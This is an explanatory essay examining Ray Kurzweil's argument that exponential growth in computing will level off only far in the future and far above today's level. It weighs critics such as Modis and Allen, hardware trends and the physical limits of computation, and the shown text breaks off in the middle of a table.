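# The argument that exponential growth will meet its ceiling only very late and very high

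## What is the claim, and what do exponential, S-curve and ceiling mean?

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, has argued since the 1990s that the power of computers grows exponentially, and that this growth is leading to a technological singularity, a period of change too fast for unaided humans to follow. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) still expects it around 2045. A common objection to such forecasts is that exponential growth always runs out of something it needs, such as food, space, energy or customers. Kurzweil accepts this but doesn't think it makes much difference.

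Kurzweil's critic Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, describes the reply in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). He writes that Kurzweil admits his exponentials will eventually become S-curves, which climb steeply and then level off, but places the levelling after the Singularity, so far into the future that "for all practical purposes it becomes irrelevant". Modis regards the whole literature as pseudo-science, but his paraphrase here is close to the original. *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, by the AI commentator Alan, reprints the 2005 chapter in which Kurzweil answers his critics. In it, Kurzweil asks whether information technology faces a limit like the one that stops an animal population from growing, and answers "yes, but not before the profound transformations" that his book describes. He concludes that the limits exist but "they're not very limiting".

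People who share this outlook are often called Singularitarians. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) uses the word for anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. In common use, it also implies a wish to help the Singularity go well.

### The growth curves

Exponential growth is growth by the same percentage in every equal period. In symbols, a quantity y grows exponentially when

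y' = ky

where y' is the amount added per unit of time and k is a constant growth rate. The doubling time, the time y takes to double, is then about 0.69/k, and it is the same at every level. Going from one million to two million takes exactly as long as going from one to two. At 7% a year, either step takes roughly ten years.

An S-curve, or sigmoid, is any curve that accelerates, passes an inflection point and then slows towards a ceiling. The standard one is the logistic curve:

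y' = k(1 − y/L)y

L is the ceiling, the level that y approaches and does not pass. The bracket is the damping term, which slows growth as y rises. While y is tiny beside L, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and the equation is almost exactly the exponential one. As y nears L, the bracket and the growth rate both shrink towards zero. The percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached, so at a quarter of the ceiling it is a quarter below its original value. Absolute growth is fastest at half the ceiling, which is the inflection point. Modis describes the same law in words, saying that the rate of growth depends both on how much growth has already happened and on how much remains, as with rabbits in a fenced field.

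The table compares an exponential with a logistic curve that initially follows it and has a ceiling of 1,000. The exponential doubles every period.

| Periods elapsed | Exponential | Logistic curve | Damping term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.7 | 0.984 |
| 6 | 64 | 60.2 | 0.940 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 0.796 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 0.494 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 0.196 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 942 | 0.058 |

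For six periods an observer would need good data to tell the columns apart. Eight periods later the exponential is seventeen times as high as the logistic curve. Modis suggests that most people would call the two curves clearly different once the gap reaches 15%, which happens when the logistic curve has covered about 13% of the distance to its ceiling. Before that, ordinary measurement noise can easily hide the difference. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that data from the growth phase carry little information about the damping term, which contains L.

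Forecasters usually draw such curves on a logarithmic chart, where each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000) instead of adding the same amount. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so it appears as a straight line with slope k. A logistic curve on the same chart starts nearly straight and then bends until it is flat.

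An exponential curve has no particular point where growth takes off, and on a logarithmic scale it is a straight line. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. An ordinary chart does seem to show a knee, but Modis points out that its position depends on the vertical scale. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. On a chart that tops out at 1,000, the line stays near the bottom for several years and then appears to take off. If the chart tops out at a million instead, the apparent take-off comes ten years later, and the stretch where it appeared before now looks flat.

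In a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) granted that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" but said that its effect on the world changes. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand people cared. Growth from 10 million nodes to 80 million had the same shape but far larger consequences. The "knee" can reasonably mean the point where the consequences become large, but that is a fact about society, so nobody can find it by inspecting the curve or use it to work out how much growth remains.

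In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking, as in y' = ky², and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. A quantity that grows exponentially is finite at every date, however fast it grows.

The word "singularity" suggests hyperbolic growth, but Kurzweil does not expect infinite rates of change. He uses the term as a metaphor for change that present-day minds cannot comprehend. He has, however, claimed more than plain exponential growth. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) calculated that the computing speed a dollar buys doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He called this "double" exponential growth because the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Such a curve bends upwards even on a logarithmic chart, but like an ordinary exponential it stays finite at every date. By his own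 later figures the acceleration did not last, since in 2024 he put the doubling time at about sixteen months. That is still very fast exponential growth, and his argument about the ceiling does not depend on anything faster.

### Four claims in one

The position that Modis reports sounds like a single thought. It contains four, and a person could accept some and reject the rest:

1. Growth in computing and machine intelligence will end.
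2. The ceiling lies many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above today's level.
3. The end is far off in time.
4. Limits can therefore be ignored in judging what will happen this century.

Kurzweil has asserted all of them in some form. On the height of the ceiling, he expected in 2005 that by 2100 the non-biological part of human intelligence would be "trillions of trillions" of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence, a factor of 10^24 or about eighty doublings. On the date, he wrote in 2001 that civilisation would not approach the limits of matter and energy this century, but that they would become an issue "within a couple of centuries". So "late" in his account means late compared with 2045, although two centuries is quite soon on any historical scale.

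*Growth can end at a low ceiling.* Kurzweil's own example is the rabbits brought to Australia, which multiplied exponentially until they ran short of food and space. The fact that all such growth ends is no evidence that any particular case ends at a high level. Kurzweil therefore also argues that computing or transmitting one bit needs so little matter and energy that physics leaves room for enormous growth. Even if he is right about physics, a forecast depends on the binding limit, which is the constraint that stops growth first. A shortage of money or electricity, or political resistance, might stop growth at a billionth of the level that physics allows.

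*A high ceiling can be close in time.* Kurzweil's own parable about how deceptive exponential growth is illustrates this. Lily pads that double every few days cover less than 1% of a lake. The owner thinks it is safe to go on holiday, and returns a few weeks later to find the lake covered and his fish dead. The ceiling, full coverage, was more than a hundred times the level when he left, but the pads reached it within weeks because that took only seven doublings.

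Steady exponential growth multiplies a quantity by about a thousand in ten doublings, a million in twenty and a billion in thirty. If the doubling time is one year, raising the ceiling a thousandfold delays reaching it by ten years. This is awkward for the argument, because faster growth reaches any given ceiling sooner. Someone who argues for both a very high ceiling and very fast growth has to calculate how long growth would take to reach that ceiling before calling the end distant.

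The claim is also ambiguous about the date. In Modis's paraphrase, the levelling comes both far in the future and after the Singularity. Kurzweil's "not before the profound transformations" gives only the order of events, so a ceiling in 2050 would satisfy it if the Singularity came in 2045. Asserting that order is not evidence for it, because a sceptic who doubts that growth will reach the Singularity is asking whether the flattening comes first. Kurzweil's case has to rest on the physics and on his expectation that a new technology will take over whenever an old one flattens.

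*Growth can meet limits that matter now even if it ends much later.* Even if growth in computing continues until 2200, scarcer materials or harder engineering could stretch the doubling time from one year to three. A thousandfold gain would then take thirty years instead of ten, and one forecast for 2045 would arrive two decades late even though growth had never stopped. Growth could also stall for ten years between one technology and the next.

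The limit could also fall on a different quantity. Kurzweil plots computations per second per dollar but forecasts intelligence, and he accepts that hardware is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for it. Each quantity has its own growth rate and ceiling. Computation could have a very high ceiling while what people or machines manage to do with it has a much lower one.

Kurzweil's practice is more careful than the slogan. In the reply to Kelly, Kurzweil says that a straight line on a logarithmic chart may be extended only after checking that the technologies to support it are available and "will not saturate". By that standard, a forecaster has to look for limits to each trend and can extend it only if none falls within the forecast period.

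### The strong position and the modest one

The strong position consists of all four claims together. Much of the present debate about AI concerns a weaker claim, that growth need not stop now, which people on both sides often confuse with the strong position. On this modest view, the trend will certainly flatten one day, at a level nobody knows, but it is reasonable to expect several more doublings before then. The modest view is compatible with a ceiling at a thousand times today's level or at 10^30 times.

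A ceiling does not have to be very high to have little effect on a short forecast. Suppose some measure of AI ability stands at 1 today and doubles every six months, which makes ten doublings in five years. With no ceiling, it would reach 1,024. A logistic curve with the same k reaches 929 if the ceiling is 10,000, 506 if it is 1,000, and 9.9 if it is 10. Raising the ceiling above 10,000 adds at most about 10% to the result, so the vast limits that Kurzweil derives from physics make almost no difference to a five-year forecast. A ceiling no more than 100 to 1,000 times today's level would lower the forecast substantially.

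The two positions also need different evidence. The strong one needs a positive argument from physics, engineering or economics that the ceiling is high, because if Sandberg and colleagues are right, the growth data cannot provide one. The modest position mostly avoids this requirement, but the same data cannot rule out a ceiling just ahead, so going from "need not stop" to "will not stop" takes some other evidence or argument.

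The distinction matters most in forecasts of danger. Kurzweil expects self-improving AI in the 2030s and writes that if humanity fails to meet the challenges of these technologies, "our very survival is in question". The height of the ceiling affects how far machines would eventually exceed human ability. But a warning about the next decade usually concerns a threshold, such as the level at which an AI system could design a pandemic pathogen or take over the work of AI researchers. Such a warning depends on whether AI reaches that threshold before growth flattens, and how soon.

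Suppose the threshold is 100 times today's level, the doubling time is still six months, and a critic proves that the ceiling is only 1,000 times today's level. This refutes the strong position, because intelligence will never become trillions of trillions of times greater. But the logistic curve still crosses the threshold in a little under three and a half years, less than a month later than the exponential would. To give any reassurance, the critic would have to show that the ceiling is below 100 times today's level, or that growth will slow for some other reason before reaching the threshold. A high physical ceiling also doesn't guarantee that ability will reach the threshold. If some other limit stops growth at 50 times today's level, ability never reaches 100, however much further the laws of physics would have allowed it to go.

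## Can one S-curve after another keep growth exponential?

Kurzweil agrees that any single technology follows an S-curve. Engineers could make vacuum tubes only so small, and a transistor on a flat chip can't be narrower than a few atoms. But he argues that computing as a whole keeps growing exponentially, because a new technology takes over whenever progress in an old one levels off. He calls each approach to solving a problem, such as a computing technology, a paradigm.

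### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases this expectation on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In a 2001 essay on the law, he argues that evolution, of living things as well as machines, uses the methods developed at one stage to create the next, so later stages come faster. His entry in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) illustrates this with computers. Engineers designed the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand, while later engineers used computers that filled in many details of the next generation's design. Kurzweil describes a second feedback in which people spend more on developing computing as it becomes more cost-effective, which raises the growth rate itself.

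In 2005 Kurzweil still called exponential growth a feature of any evolutionary process. His latest version of the law of accelerating returns, from 2024, is narrower. It covers information technologies, whose cost, he argues, falls exponentially because each improvement helps engineers design the next.

The 2001 essay includes a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to the computing power available:

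V = aW and W' = bV

Substituting the first equation into the second gives W' = abW, which is exponential growth with k = ab. He then lets total spending on computation, N, grow exponentially as well. Knowledge now accumulates as W' = bNV, so the growth rate becomes abN and itself rises exponentially. This is the double exponential growth he claimed in 2001.

The model has no damping term, so a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of useful knowledge, however much engineers already know. That assumption already implies exponential growth, so the equations can't be evidence that growth will continue. That evidence has to come from the history of computing.

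### Five paradigms and the expected sixth

Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by the number of instructions per second that $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. He divides them into five paradigms:

1. electromechanical calculators, such as the machines that processed the United States census of 1890
2. relay-based machines, which codebreakers used in the Second World War
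3. vacuum-tube computers, such as the one with which the broadcaster CBS predicted Eisenhower's election
4. computers built from separate transistors, which controllers used in the first space launches
5. integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip, from about 1958

Moore's law, the observation by Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth of Kurzweil's computing paradigms. Since growth began long before chips existed, Kurzweil infers that it doesn't depend on them. By his count, computers took ninety years to reach the first million instructions per second for $1,000, and by 2001 the industry was adding that much every day.

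Kurzweil (2001) argues in *One Half of an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, that a successor turns up when it is needed because the pressure to find a new paradigm grows as the limits of the current one become visible. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and still maintain the vacuum, they turned to transistors, which work on a different principle. Kurzweil expected flat chips to reach their limits in ten to fifteen years and pointed to dozens of projects already under way on a sixth paradigm, computing in three dimensions. He favored circuits made of carbon nanotubes, and claimed that a cubic inch of them would be a million times more powerful than the human brain.

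Pressure to find a successor does not guarantee that people will find one, even if they search hard. Kurzweil has two further reasons for confidence. One is that engineers search with better tools each time. The other is that the resources behind technological evolution are "relatively unbounded", unlike the food of a rabbit population. In his account, each stage provides the tools for the next, and human ingenuity and changing markets keep creating new options.

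Lanier had objected that not every trend continues, and transport is an obvious example. Kurzweil concedes that transport is "resting at the top of an S-curve". He says phone calls and virtual meetings now serve many of the purposes people used to travel for, so there is little pressure for a new paradigm. A sceptic could reply that many people would still like to cross an ocean in two hours, and that aircraft stayed slow because flying faster uses so much fuel. On either explanation, a major technology can stay on a plateau for decades without a successor.

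The computing record contains four changes of paradigm, all successful. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for someone who starts with no idea how likely success is, gives a five in six chance that the next successor arrives, but only an even chance that the next five all do. Both estimates are too high, because Kurzweil chose computing as his main example after it had kept growing. A fair sample would also include technologies whose growth stalled, such as passenger aircraft.

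### What the successors have to achieve

Suppose each new S-curve multiplies the level of computing by a factor r, and one arrives every T years. After t years there have been t/T curves, so the level has grown by

r^(t/T)

If each paradigm multiplies computing by r and lasts for a time T, growth is exponential, with a doubling time of T divided by the number of doublings in r. For example, if each paradigm brings a thousandfold gain, or about ten doublings, and lasts fifteen years, computing doubles every year and a half. The curve will have bumps where one paradigm replaces another, but on a logarithmic chart the bumps lie along a straight line.

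If each S-curve instead adds the same absolute amount, the total grows only linearly. In a third case, each paradigm still multiplies the level, but by a smaller factor than the one before. The table compares the three cases, all starting with a paradigm that takes computing from 1 to 100. In the last column, each factor is the square root of the previous one (100, 10, 3.2 and so on).

| Paradigms completed | Same factor each time | Same amount added | Shrinking factor |
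|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 199 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 million | 298 | 3,162 |
| 4 | 100 million | 397 | 5,623 |
| 5 | 10 billion | 496 | 7,499 |
| No end to paradigms | no ceiling | no ceiling | 10,000 |

In the last column, growth still has a ceiling even though new inventions never run out. Kurzweil therefore has to show that successive inventions will keep bringing gains of about the same factor, not just that engineers will always find something new.

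New paradigms also have to arrive quickly enough to keep growth exponential. If each paradigm multiplies computing by 100 but lasts twice as long as the one before, starting with ten years, then five paradigms take 310 years instead of 50. Computing keeps growing, but its doubling time gets longer with each paradigm. Kurzweil expected paradigms to get shorter. In 2001 he estimated that, across technology as a whole, the time between paradigm shifts was halving every decade.

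His argument for a constant factor is that "Innovation is multiplicative, not additive", as he put it in the Edge entry. Independent improvements do multiply. If a better circuit doubles a computer's speed and a better processor design doubles it again, the computer is four times as fast. This explains why gains compound, but it doesn't determine how large they are. Ten successive improvements of 5% also multiply, but they give a total factor of only 1.6.

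### Did the data ever follow the claimed exponential?

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi compared the popular versions of the law with what the semiconductor industry had done, and concluded that they had not held over the preceding decades. Moore had made a technical point about the most economical number of components to put on a chip, which other people extended to processor speed, the price of computing and even social change. Modis notes that the doubling time has also changed. Moore began with one year in 1965, the Intel executive David House made it eighteen months, and Moore settled on two years in 1975.

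Kurzweil replied to Tuomi in *Exponential Growth an Illusion?* (2003). He argued that the proper measure is the price-performance of computing, meaning how much computation a given sum buys, and that a dispute about the exact doubling time does not disprove exponential growth. He had already argued in 2001 that computing speed per unit cost was a better measure than transistor counts because it reflects every kind of ingenuity, such as improvements in how a processor handles instructions.

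The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a slower doubling delays every later milestone, which matters a lot to someone who publishes dated forecasts. If the doubling time keeps lengthening, growth isn't exponential. Modis takes the successive revisions of Moore's law as a sign of an S-curve, though he admits they may not prove it.

### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves attack the assumption that progress makes further progress easier. They grant that a singularity "might one day occur" but expect it to take a very long time. They therefore dispute Kurzweil's date without claiming that the ceiling is low.

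AI Impacts, in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, breaks Allen and Greaves's argument into steps. They argue that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to get the software, researchers must understand the brain scientifically in detail, duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves think science could supply the detailed understanding by 2045 only if it sped up enormously, and they expect it to meet a "complexity brake" instead. They write that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons (reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011).

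This brake is easy to add to Kurzweil's model. If a given amount of computing yields less new knowledge as knowledge accumulates, so that W' is proportional to the square root of W instead of W, knowledge grows roughly with the square of time. Waiting ten times as long then yields about a hundred times as much knowledge. Growth still has no ceiling, but it is no longer exponential.

Rising spending can restore exponential growth. If spending (N) grows exponentially in the same braked model, knowledge (W) eventually grows in proportion to N², so when spending doubles every two years, knowledge doubles every year. Exponential growth can thus survive quite severe diminishing returns, but only as long as society keeps increasing its spending exponentially. A lack of money may then limit growth, even if ideas don't run out.

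In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay and didn't address the book's arguments. The book has a section on the brain's complexity, and Kurzweil had given Lanier the core of his answer in 2001. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes of data, which he reduces to 23 million by removing repetition. That is smaller than Microsoft Word, while a description of all the brain's connections would take about a million times as much data as the genome. Most of the detail must therefore arise as the brain develops, through partly random wiring that experience then organises. On this view, researchers need to discover the processes that build and train a brain, which are much simpler than the brain itself.

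The argument does show that the starting instructions are short. But short instructions can be very hard to interpret, particularly when they work only inside a living cell and rely heavily on its chemistry. Kurzweil's own figures for software are also modest. He told Lanier that programmers' productivity doubles about every six years, compared with every year for hardware. At those rates, programmers' productivity would double about seven times from 2001 to 2045, growing roughly 160-fold, while hardware would improve about 18 trillion-fold.

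Kurzweil's conclusion has held up better than his view of the most promising route to it. In 2001 he expected detailed models of the several hundred regions of the brain within thirty years, and he cited the researcher Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing. AI advanced mainly by another route. In 2024 Kurzweil credited better algorithms and very large data sets with producing systems that write essays and pass bar exams. Engineers built those systems without a detailed understanding of the brain, so a brake on neuroscience did not hold AI back in the way Allen and Greaves had expected. Kurzweil had described this outcome well when he told Lanier that neural networks and other self-organising methods could produce complex behaviour that their designers neither programmed nor predicted.

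Progress could still slow elsewhere if chip designers and AI researchers also find each improvement harder than the last. The success of one route around an obstacle in brain science is little evidence either way.

### Modis's larger S-curve

Modis accepts that S-curves come in series, but he argues that the series as a whole follows a larger S-curve, which eventually flattens too. In his two historical examples, chemists discovered the stable elements over three centuries in four fairly regular phases of growth, and Italy built its railways in three waves. Both sequences were S-shaped overall. The number of stable elements is finite, so further waves could not have kept discoveries growing exponentially.

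He also offers a way of judging how far the larger curve has got. In his model the small curves are short at the beginning, longest around the middle, and short again near the end. These are some of his values:

| Length of the current life cycle, relative to the longest | Share of the ceiling reached, first half | Share of the ceiling reached, second half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 0.30 | 12.8% | 87.2% |
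| 0.41 | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.70 | 31.4% | 68.6% |
| 1.00 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Modis imagines a labourer who loads computers onto trucks and notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as they used to. He suggests the labourer could work out from this alone that the technology is about 87% exhausted.

The table is symmetrical, so a life cycle of 0.30 fits a technology at 13% of its ceiling as well as one at 87%. The labourer settles on 87% because cycles have been getting shorter, which in the S-curve model happens only after the midpoint. But Kurzweil's theory also predicts shortening cycles, and he takes them as evidence of acceleration. To decide between Modis and Kurzweil, the labourer would have to open the boxes and test the computers. If Modis is right, each new computer model should bring a smaller gain as the technology nears its ceiling, whereas Kurzweil's theory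 requires each to improve performance by roughly the same factor.

Modis applied the method to Microsoft's Windows. The longest gap between versions had followed Windows XP. The gap after Vista was 57% as long, and the gap after Windows 7 would be 53% as long if Windows 8 appeared in 2012. He concluded that Windows would then be between 69% and 80% exhausted and that its growth would end by the late 2020s. Windows 8 did appear in 2012, but the gap between Windows 10 in 2015 and Windows 11 in 2021 was more than six years, longer than the one after XP. By the logic of the table, this moved the midpoint more than a decade later. The method depends on knowing which cycle is the longest, and nobody can know that until the series is over.

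Modis also weakens his own conclusion by allowing that a new series of S-curves may slowly begin from about 2030. If one larger curve can follow another, the question of whether successive curves can keep growth exponential applies to the larger curves too. Kurzweil accepts an outermost curve, since he wrote in 2001 that the growth of computation would continue until intelligence saturates the universe. The two agree that a larger S-curve exists but disagree by many orders of magnitude about its height. The pattern of small curves cannot settle this disagreement, because in its early stages a series with a constant growth factor looks much like one whose factor slowly shrinks.

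### The hardware record since 2005

In 2001 Kurzweil described Moore's law as the industry putting twice as many transistors on a chip every two years, with the circuits also running twice as fast because the electrons had less far to travel. Together these gains quadrupled computing power every two years, which is equivalent to doubling it every year.

The second gain stopped at about the time his 2005 book appeared. Smaller transistors had used proportionally less power, so designers could raise the clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes each second, without overheating the chip. By the mid-2000s transistors were so small that current leaked through them even when they were off, and designers could no longer do this. The fastest desktop processors ran at nearly 4 billion cycles per second in 2005 and at about 6 billion two decades later, whereas the old pace would have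 raised clock speeds about a thousandfold.

Manufacturers responded by putting several processors on each chip. For work that divides into many similar pieces, programmers turned to graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. Parallel processors help only where the work can be split up. If 5% of a task has to happen in sequence, even unlimited processors make the whole task at most twenty times faster. Neural network training splits up extremely well, which is one reason AI benefited more from the change than most other software did.

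The price-performance of computing kept growing, but more slowly than Kurzweil had projected. His 2001 formula for double exponential growth implies that a dollar in 2023 should buy about 220,000 times as much computing as in 2005. In 2024 he put the actual increase at 11,200 times, about one-twentieth of that. At a doubling time of sixteen months, growth makes up a factor of twenty in less than six years.

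Measuring GPUs alone gives a much slower trend. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), examined 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that the computing speed a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years. Over eighteen years that rate would give a gain of only about 150 times. Kurzweil's chart records the best price-performance of any kind of machine, so it includes the jump from general-purpose processors to specialised ones, which a study of GPUs alone leaves out. That jump is a real gain, but it is also an S-curve. Once most of the work has moved to specialised chips, further growth has to come from making those chips better or cheaper.

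Kurzweil's published series ends in 2023. For his trend to continue, a dollar in 2026 would have to buy nearly five times as much computing as in 2023. On the GPU trend, it would buy a little over twice as much. Recent AI chip designs suggest that the faster rate has become hard to sustain. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion transistors on one piece of silicon. Its successor, the B200 of 2024, has 208 billion, but Nvidia reached that number by joining two pieces in one package, which makes the chip more powerful without making each transistor cheaper.

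In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts describes the 2045 date as largely an extrapolation from hardware. The date depends partly on $1,000 buying about 10^17 computations per second in the early 2030s. Whether it will by then depends heavily on which of the two trends continues.

No clear sixth paradigm has yet followed the integrated circuit. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional computing to take over. Manufacturers have moved partly in that direction, with flash memory that stacks hundreds of layers of cells and AI chips that sit beside stacks of memory. But the transistors that do the arithmetic still lie mostly in a single layer of silicon, and nanotube computers are still confined to the laboratory. By Kurzweil's dates, the first four paradigms together lasted 68 years, from 1890 to about 1958, and the integrated circuit has now lasted just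 as long. In computing, at least, the time between paradigms has not been halving every decade.

Kurzweil could answer that the GPU is a new paradigm, since it took over when clock speeds stalled, much as his theory predicts, and AI has relied heavily on it. But a GPU is an integrated circuit, and if a new arrangement of the same transistors counts as a paradigm, then so do many earlier changes in chip design that he placed within his fifth paradigm. By his original list, the gains since 2005 came from engineers getting more out of an old paradigm than he expected. The industry has not yet shown that it can replace the silicon chip with something better by a similar factor.

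## How high are the physical ceilings, and how soon would steady growth reach them?

Even if new kinds of computer keep replacing old ones, the series has to end when engineers run out of better ways to arrange matter and energy. In the 2005 chapter that Alan reprints, Kurzweil calls the objection that growth exhausts its resources "The Criticism from Malthus", after the English economist who argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply. Kurzweil replies by estimating how much computing the laws of physics would allow.

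Kurzweil starts with a "cold" computer that weighs one kilogram. It has about 10^25 atoms and, he estimates, could store about 10^27 bits. Interactions between its particles could change each bit at least 10^15 times a second, for a total of about 10^42 calculations per second. He puts this at 10^16 times the combined power of all biological brains, and thinks a hot computer could be up to 10^8 times faster. He gives at least 10^70 calculations per second for the matter and energy of the solar system, and about 10^90 for the universe.

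The larger figures are rough. At 10^42 calculations per second per kilogram, reaching 10^70 per second takes 10^28 kilograms of computer, about four times the mass of all the planets, so the builders would need material from the Sun unless their computers ran hot. Kurzweil also writes that his figure for the universe matches an independent analysis by Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT. But Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* calculates the total number of operations the universe can have performed since it began, about 10^120 on about 10^90 bits. Spread over the age of the universe, that is about 10^102 operations per second. Kurzweil's 10^90 calculations per second therefore matches Lloyd's number of bits, which is a different quantity. The error doesn't weaken Kurzweil's argument, since Lloyd's total implies a higher rate than his own.

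### The energy needed to erase a bit

Kurzweil's confidence rests largely on how little energy computing requires in principle. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least

kT ln 2

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A one-watt device could erase more than 10^20 bits every second at that price.

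Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) why erasing a bit can produce heat. At the level of individual particles, two different starting states never lead to the same final state. So when a computer resets a bit to 0, the information about whether it previously held 0 or 1 must survive somewhere. If that information doesn't move to another bit, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

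Ordinary computers erase information all the time. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the gate has lost information and must give off heat.

Present chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum, though the gap is much smaller than one might infer from Kurzweil's figures. Nvidia's H100 draws up to 700 watts and performs about 10^15 simple arithmetic operations a second, so each operation uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules. That is about 240 million times the minimum for erasing one bit, but a single multiplication erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, which is only an illustrative guess, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum. Its energy efficiency could then double about eighteen more times before reaching the minimum, which would take about 36 years at two years per doubling.

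A real chip of this type would have to stop improving earlier, because heat also makes its switches flip by accident. If a conventional switch uses energy E per operation, the probability of an accidental flip is very roughly e^(−E/kT). At Landauer's minimum, that probability is one half, which makes the switch useless. At 40kT, it is about four in a billion billion. That energy is nearly sixty times the minimum, so using it removes about six of the eighteen doublings. Conventional chips may therefore have only about twelve doublings of efficiency left, a factor of roughly 4,000.

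Kurzweil's far higher ceilings depend on computing without erasing information. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps, meaning steps whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes in three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the first two, which stay unchanged, so no information is lost. A reversible computer could draw energy from a battery for each step and return it afterwards. Landauer's limit would then apply only when the computer corrects errors, sends out results or clears its memory.

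Those exceptions matter a great deal at the speeds Kurzweil has in mind. If his cold kilogram performed 10^42 operations a second at room temperature and erased one bit each time, it would give off about 3 × 10^21 watts, more than 16,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. To give off only one kilowatt, it could erase only one bit in every three billion billion operations. Reversible circuits also lose more energy the faster they run. Engineers have built some that waste much less energy than conventional ones, but none that come close to this performance.

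Reversible computing doesn't remove the ceiling altogether. Krauss and Starkman point out in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that a computer with finite memory must eventually erase old information to make room for new observations. They conclude that no finite system can perform infinitely many computations on a finite supply of energy.

### Lloyd's limit for one kilogram

Landauer's limit concerns the energy that a computer turns into heat. Lloyd's concerns the energy it contains, and so applies even to a perfectly reversible machine. For a bit to change, its physical state has to turn into a clearly different one, and in quantum mechanics this takes time. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^-34 joule-seconds. The system can therefore perform at most

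2E/πħ

operations per second. Lloyd inserts the whole energy content of one kilogram of matter, which by E = mc² is about 9 × 10^16 joules, and obtains 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. The design of the computer makes no difference. If engineers divide the energy among a thousand times as many logic gates, each gate runs a thousand times more slowly and the total stays the same.

To reach this limit, the machine would have to turn all its mass into energy and use all of that energy for logic. Lloyd describes the resulting memory as a plasma at about a billion degrees, which would look like a thermonuclear explosion. The builders would have to control every particle in it and keep the error rate below one in ten billion operations. Even then, removing the errors would require a flow of 4 × 10^26 watts through the one-litre machine, which is about the total power output of the Sun. Lloyd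 warns that there is "no guarantee that these limits will ever be attained".

He considers ordinary matter a more plausible material. If each of the roughly 10^25 atomic nuclei in a kilogram stored one bit, and the forces between nuclei and electrons changed that bit 10^15 times a second, the computer would perform about 10^40 operations per second. Kurzweil's cold computer is a hundred times faster because he allows a hundred bits per atom. Experimenters have stored bits on single atoms and nuclei, but only a handful at a time. Getting data in and out would also be slow, since reading a memory of 10^23 bits one bit after another would take thousands of years at a trillion bits per second.

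So the gap between the theoretical limit and a machine someone might one day build is at least ten orders of magnitude, and probably far more. The gap is much larger for a machine that erases bits in the usual way and has to stay cool. At room temperature, a kilowatt can power about 3.5 × 10^23 erasures a second, which is 27 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's limit.

### How long the growth would take

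These ceilings say nothing about dates until they are combined with a growth rate. If a quantity now stands at y and doubles every T years, then after t years it has reached y × 2^(t/T). Setting this equal to the ceiling L and solving for t gives the waiting time:

t = T × log2(L/y)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between today's level and the ceiling. Each order of magnitude takes about 3.3 doublings, so 35 orders of magnitude take about 116 doublings, or about 230 years at two years per doubling.

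The table applies the formula to Kurzweil's and Lloyd's ceilings, starting from the 10^15 operations per second of a single H100. Kurzweil gave the sixteen-month doubling time in 2024 for the amount of computing a dollar buys.

| Ceiling | Operations per second | Doublings | Years, doubling every 12 months | Every 16 months | Every 2 years |
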